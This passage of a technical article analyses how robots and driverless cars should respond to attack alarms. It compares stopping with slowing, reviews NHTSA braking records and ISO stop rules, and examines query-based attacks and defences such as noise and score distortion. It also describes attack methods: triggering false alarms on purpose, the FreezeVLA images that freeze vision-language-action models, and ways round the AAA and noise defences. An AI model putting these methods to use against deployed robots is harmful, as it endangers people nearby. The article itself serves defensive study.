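Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are real, $B$ the harm that a response prevents in a real attack and $C$ the harm it causes when there is no attack. The response is worthwhile if

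$$pB>(1-p)\,C$$

If 9% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, $B$ has to be at least about ten times $C$. Saving the images for later passes this test because its $C$ is almost zero. Whether stopping the robot passes depends on what the robot is doing.

### Six responses on three robots

An alarm might come from a kitchen arm carrying a pan of hot oil, a driverless car travelling at 30 metres a second, or a warehouse robot moving shelves in an area closed to the public.

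| Response | Arm with a hot pan | Car on a fast road | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | Fine for a new instruction, but without new images the arm moves blind | The car covers 30 metres for every second without images | Usually safe at low speed |
| Close the account | The pan is still in the air | Could cut the car off from a remote planner | Could halt every robot on a shared account |
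| Slow down | Less splashing and more time to react | Safe if gradual | Costs a little time |
| Ask a person | Works once the pan is down | Too slow for an urgent decision | Works if staff are nearby |
| Stop | Leaves hot oil in mid-air, or drops it if the gripper loses power | Risks a collision from behind | Usually safe, but may block an aisle |
| Log and investigate | Helps against the next attempt only | Helps against the next attempt only | Helps against the next attempt only |

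The arm could put the pan down at a stored position, using its joint and force sensors instead of the suspect camera, and then stop. This works only if that spot is still clear. The car could stay in its lane, let the gap in front grow, and pull over later if the alarm persists. The warehouse robot is the only one of the three that can sensibly stop by default and wait for someone to look.

Asking a person doesn't always help. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Waymo car that got stuck because of traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. It called remote operators twice, which made things worse, and a road assistance team had to come out. The passenger lost more than ten minutes.

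### What needless braking has done on the road

NHTSA, the US federal road safety regulator, has records of cars that braked for no good reason. These give some idea of how much harm an unwanted stop does, though none of the cases involved an attacker, as far as the records show.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's driverless cars had contributed to four collisions. In one case, according to Zoox, a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. NHTSA also counted 47 Honda CR-V and Accord crashes that needless emergency braking may have caused, and its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers two more Honda models. NHTSA's Tesla investigation, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), had the most reports but found no crashes.

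| Vehicles | Number investigated | Reported problem | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox driverless cars | 258 | Hard braking | 4 | 3 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | – | 1,294 complaints to the agency | 47 | 93 incidents with injuries |
| Honda Insight and Passport | About 295,000 | 475 incidents | 3 | 8 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | About 25,900 cars | 0 | 0 |

The crash rates aren't comparable, because the counts come from different mixes of complaints and company data. But the Tesla record suggests why so many events caused so little harm. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which a driverless car has no one to do.

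After an alarm on a fast road, a car should slow down gently, if at all, because hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. If a car brakes fully from 30 metres a second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by 45 metres. A driver following one second behind has only 30 metres, so would hit the car. If the car instead loses 15 miles an hour over two seconds, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres in that time, even if the driver behind does not react.

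Carmakers can reduce needless braking with software, as Zoox did. *Product Update* (Blank, 2026) announced new software for some Accords and CR-Vs because the cars might slow down unexpectedly. An attacker who triggers a detector on purpose poses a different problem, because the detector may be working as intended.

### Deliberate false alarms

If a robot stops whenever recent images look too much alike, an attacker can stop it just by showing it similar images. With a 50-neighbour rule and ten images a second, holding a large picture in front of a waiting robot for about five seconds would be enough. The picture doesn't have to fool the policy, so the attacker doesn't need to search for one that does.

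The alarm could then keep itself going, because the stopped robot's own images would continue to trigger it after the attacker had left.

Closing an account that sends suspicious queries could leave a whole fleet of robots without their remote planner, if the maker connects them all through that account. An attacker might cause this by making a single robot send such queries.

Attackers can exploit overcautious software in a similar way even when there is no detector. Wan and colleagues looked for roadside objects that make driving software stop or give up a manoeuvre needlessly. They found nine such flaws in three open-source planners, and seven of the flaws could cause a permanent stop. In one, the software adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to objects at the roadside and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the car's, which is 2.11 metres. If a lane is 2.9 metres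 wide and has a cardboard box just outside each edge, the two margins leave 2.10 metres, so the car stops even though the lane is 0.79 metres wider than the car.

Attackers can also freeze the policy itself. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered camera images so that a VLA would output "do nothing" or end its action sequence, whatever instruction it received. They had full access to the model and changed each colour value by at most 4/255. To make one image work for many instructions, they alternated between rewording the instructions to resist the attack and adjusting the image to overcome the new wording.

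| Model | Random noise | Image made with one instruction | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0% | 2.5% | 59.8% |

The noise column shows that ordinary disturbance rarely freezes these models. The attack needs the model's gradients and control of every pixel, so it is still far from something an attacker could do with a sign in the street. The experiments show that an attacker can cause inaction, but they don't measure how much harm the inaction does. The researchers point out that people can mistake a frozen robot for one that has finished its job, which delays help. A frozen robot's camera also keeps the same view, so the altered image keeps working, whereas a wrong movement might change the view and end the attack.

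A maker could limit how often a query alarm may stop the robot, say to twice an hour, but an attacker could then use up both stops before showing the sign meant for the real attack. Requiring a second kind of evidence before a stop, such as an unexplained change in the robot's plan, would be harder to abuse because the attacker would have to affect the policy as well as the detector. Neither measure helps against cruder ways to stop the robot, such as the jamming and false sensor signals that Li and colleagues list as causes of shutdowns.

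### What standards require of a protective stop

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) sets separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for example when someone walks through a light curtain. The robot keeps the program's state during a protective stop so that work can resume.

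The standard's 2011 edition required a protective stop to halt all the robot's motion and remove or control the power to its drives, while still allowing control of any other hazard. One permitted version left the drives powered and monitored whether the robot stayed still. The 2025 edition also has requirements for monitored standstill, holding position, and limiting stopping time and distance. For the arm with the pan, a monitored standstill is better than cutting the power, provided the gripper keeps its hold. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers whole installations, adds requirements for stopping associated equipment, which could include the hob in a factory kitchen.

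Both parts also cover restart interlocks, which prevent a stopped machine from starting again without a deliberate reset. These protect people near the robot, but they also prolong the stoppage after each false alarm. If someone needs five minutes to reach and reset a robot, an attacker who triggers twelve alarms an hour could keep it out of action all day. A query detector is therefore a poor trigger for a protective stop, especially since searching for a working sign is not in itself an immediate danger.

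The standards became harmonised under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, so makers can use them to show that their robots meet its requirements. But ISO's *Robotics* (2025) limits Part 1 to industrial settings and excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach. Part 1 would therefore cover a picking arm in a warehouse but not the delivery robot outside the flats.

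### Waiting before reacting

An immediate reaction tells the attacker which query raised the alarm. Chen and colleagues estimate how much an attacker could learn about their secret encoder from the moment an account closes. The attacker sends 50 queries, then further ones that each have a chance $q$ of triggering an alarm, and notes which one closes the account. On average this reveals

$$H=\frac{-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)}{q}$$

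bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The attacker learns most per query when $q$ is about 1/18, which gives the estimate of 5.6 bits from about 68 queries.

The service can reveal less by closing accounts only at preset query counts. If it always waits for the next power of two and no account makes more than $2^{20}$ queries (about a million), there are only 21 possible closing points, so each closure reveals at most $\log_2 21\approx 4.4$ bits. But an attacker caught just after query 1,024 can keep going until query 2,048. Closing points 10% apart allow at most 10% more queries but reveal up to 6.7 bits.

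| When the service closes the account | Most that one closure can reveal | Revealed to the attacker described above | Accounts the best attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | About 20 bits | 5.6 bits | 97 |
| At the next count on the 10% schedule | 6.7 bits | About 2.9 bits | 88 |
| At the next power of two | 4.4 bits | About 1.1 bits | Perhaps 49 |

The 6.7 bits is an upper limit, while the 5.6 bits for an immediate closure is the yield of one efficient strategy, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The upper limit for an immediate closure is 20 bits, because it could come at any of about a million counts. Against that same strategy, the 10% schedule leaks half as much as an immediate closure does, and the defender loses only nine of the 97 accounts.

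The same reasoning applies to anything a prober can see a robot do on the street. If the delivery robot stops or turns round as soon as the detector flags the third sign, the prober learns that this sign was too similar to the others. The prober learns nothing if the robot carries on and the alarm goes quietly to a reviewer. The company could change the robot's route the following Monday, along with its other route changes, so that the timing reveals little. The prober may find a working sign in the meantime. That risk is probably acceptable for a sign that halts a delivery robot, but it wouldn't be for one that could make a car drive through a red light.

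### Adding random noise

Some defences don't need to detect an attack because they make every query less informative. *Random noise defences* add small random changes to each input or to the model's internal features. The same image then gets a slightly different score each time, so the attacker has trouble telling whether a change to the image helped. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) notes that, with this noise, an attack that tries nearby images and keeps the best one moves almost at random.

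In the earlier two-pixel example, the attacker compared a score of 12% with one of 8%. If noise gives each score a random error of 5 percentage points, the lower score will appear higher 29% of the time.

The attacker can respond by sending each image several times and averaging the answers. With ten queries per image, the comparison is wrong less than 4% of the time, but each step of the attack takes ten times as many queries. Averaging over $M$ queries reduces random error by a factor of $\sqrt M$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries.

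Averaging can help an attacker even when the total number of queries stays the same. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), attackers who averaged five or ten answers weakened randomised defences on CIFAR-10, although they could take only a fifth or a tenth as many steps. Adding noise to the features still protected better in that test. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) argues that averaging has limited value, particularly when the noise is large compared with the attacker's test step, because one term in its error bound doesn't shrink. But this is an upper bound on the attacker's error, so it doesn't prove that the error has to be that large.

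Noise also makes the model less accurate. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested two noise levels on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet classifier had labelled correctly. With no attack, accuracy fell from 100% to 97.4% at the lower level and 95.8% at the higher. On a robot that processes ten images a second, the higher level would add about 25 wrong labels a minute.

### Distorting the confidence scores

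A service can avoid this loss by changing only the scores it reports. An attacker who sees scores usually tracks the margin, which is the current label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The label changes when the margin falls below zero.

A defence called AAA misreports the margin so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. Its first version did this consistently, so an attacker could choose the changes that appeared to make the attack worse. In a later version, the reported margin rises over some stretches and falls over others. Fu and colleagues got around this version by switching direction whenever the attack stopped making progress.

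Their own method, the Dashed Line Defense, divides the margin into intervals of length $\tau$. For a true margin that lies $\ell$ above the bottom of its interval, $b$, the service reports one of two values:

$$\text{upper}=b+h\tau+(1-h)\,\ell\qquad\qquad \text{lower}=b+h\tau-h\,\ell$$

The choice switches back and forth many times within each interval. With the settings from the experiments, $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$, the interval from 6 to 12 gives values such as these:

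| True margin | Reported, upper value | Reported, lower value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 7.2 |

Suppose the attacker's image has a true margin of 11 and the service reports 11.3. The next image has a true margin of 10 but the service reports 6.6, so the attacker keeps it. A better image with a true margin of 8 now looks worse, because the service reports either 9.2 or 7.2. The attacker rejects it and is stuck, unless a single step brings the true margin below 6.

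For a version that picks the upper value at random with probability $p$, Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary attack succeeds with a probability of at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$$

even with unlimited queries, if the margin starts at $\tau$ or more and no step changes it by more than $\epsilon$. With $p=0.5$ and steps of at most 0.5, the limit is about 0.05%. With steps of up to 3, it is 50%. The guarantee therefore says little about attacks that make large jumps, and it covers only attackers who accept nothing but apparent improvements.

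The experiments gave the Square Attack 2,500 queries per image and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. Besides the ordinary attack, Fu and colleagues tried switching direction, accepting some apparently worse images at a fixed rate, and accepting fewer of them as time went on (annealing). The table gives the share of images that WideResNet still labelled correctly:

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary | Switching direction | Fixed rate | Annealing |
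|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 5.9% | 36.4% | 58.1% |
| Input noise, lower level | 97.4% | 46.4% | 55.5% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Input noise, higher level | 95.8% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| AAA, first version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% | 70.8% | 61.9% |
| AAA, later version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 71.9% | 64.8% | 60.9% |

The Dashed Line Defense has the best worst result, at 60.9%. However, that result comes from annealing, a weak attack that leaves even the undefended model with 58.1%. A tactic that is strong against an undefended model and also works despite the distortion might do much more damage. The experiments also don't include an attacker who averages repeated queries, so the results for input noise are probably too favourable.

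Averaging repeated queries doesn't help against the standard Dashed Line Defense, because the same image always gets the same answer. It would work against the random version. With $p=0.5$, the average of the two reported values is

$$b+h\tau+(0.5-h)\,\ell$$

which at $h=0.3$ rises by 0.2 for every 1 that the true margin rises, so the average puts the images back in the right order. This is expensive, though. In the middle of an interval, confirming an improvement of 1 would take about 880 queries for each image by the usual statistical standard. Against the standard version, an attacker could perhaps average over slightly different images instead of identical ones.

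The method needs almost no computing. It never changes a label, so it does nothing against attacks that use only labels. It could protect a hosted sign classifier that returns scores, but it wouldn't help against someone who sees only how a robot behaves, because the method works by distorting scores and that person receives none.

### When the attacker can watch the robot move

Adding noise works less well for a controller than for a classifier, because noise that hides the controller's behaviour from an attacker also disturbs the robot. Suppose noise on the camera images gives an arm's speed a random error of 2 centimetres a second in each of its 50 actions a second. An attacker who films the arm for ten seconds can average 500 actions and measure the intended speed to within about a millimetre a second. Over the same ten seconds, the arm would drift by about 9 millimetres if nothing corrected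 the errors.

If the noise changed only once a second, the attacker's measurement would be off by about 6 millimetres a second, but the pan would drift by about 6 centimetres. The drift is the error in the average speed multiplied by the time, so the defender can't increase the attacker's error without also increasing the drift. An arm that uses feedback to cancel the drift also cancels the noise that the attacker would have had to average out.

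The delivery robot makes about 300 decisions as it passes a sign, so fresh noise in every image would mostly average out within one pass. A maker could instead apply the same random shift or brightening to every image in a pass. The attacker would then need nine passes to cut the resulting measurement error to a third. But an unlucky shift could make the robot misread an ordinary sign for the whole pass rather than in a single image.

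A company that hosts a policy can give coarser answers by withholding confidence scores or rounding the actions. The rounded actions must still be precise enough for the job. Rounding positions to the nearest centimetre introduces errors of up to 5 millimetres, which may be fine for moving boxes but too much for plugging in a cable.

A robot can also reveal less by making its visible motion coarser. If a delivery robot slows down gradually as it becomes more confident that it sees a stop sign, its speed works much like a confidence score. If it slows to the same speed near every sign and then either stops or drives on, a bystander learns only the final decision. In the classifier experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, attacks that used only labels needed more than 200 times as many queries as attacks that used scores. However, halving a speed of 1.5 metres a second for 10 metres near each sign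 adds about 7 seconds per sign, or four and a half minutes on a route with 40 signs.

Coarser motion would be dangerous on a fast road, because other drivers rely on seeing a car begin to slow. It also cannot hide whether a robot has stopped, so it would hinder an attacker who refines one sign in small steps much more than one who tries nine crude signs and waits for the robot to stop.
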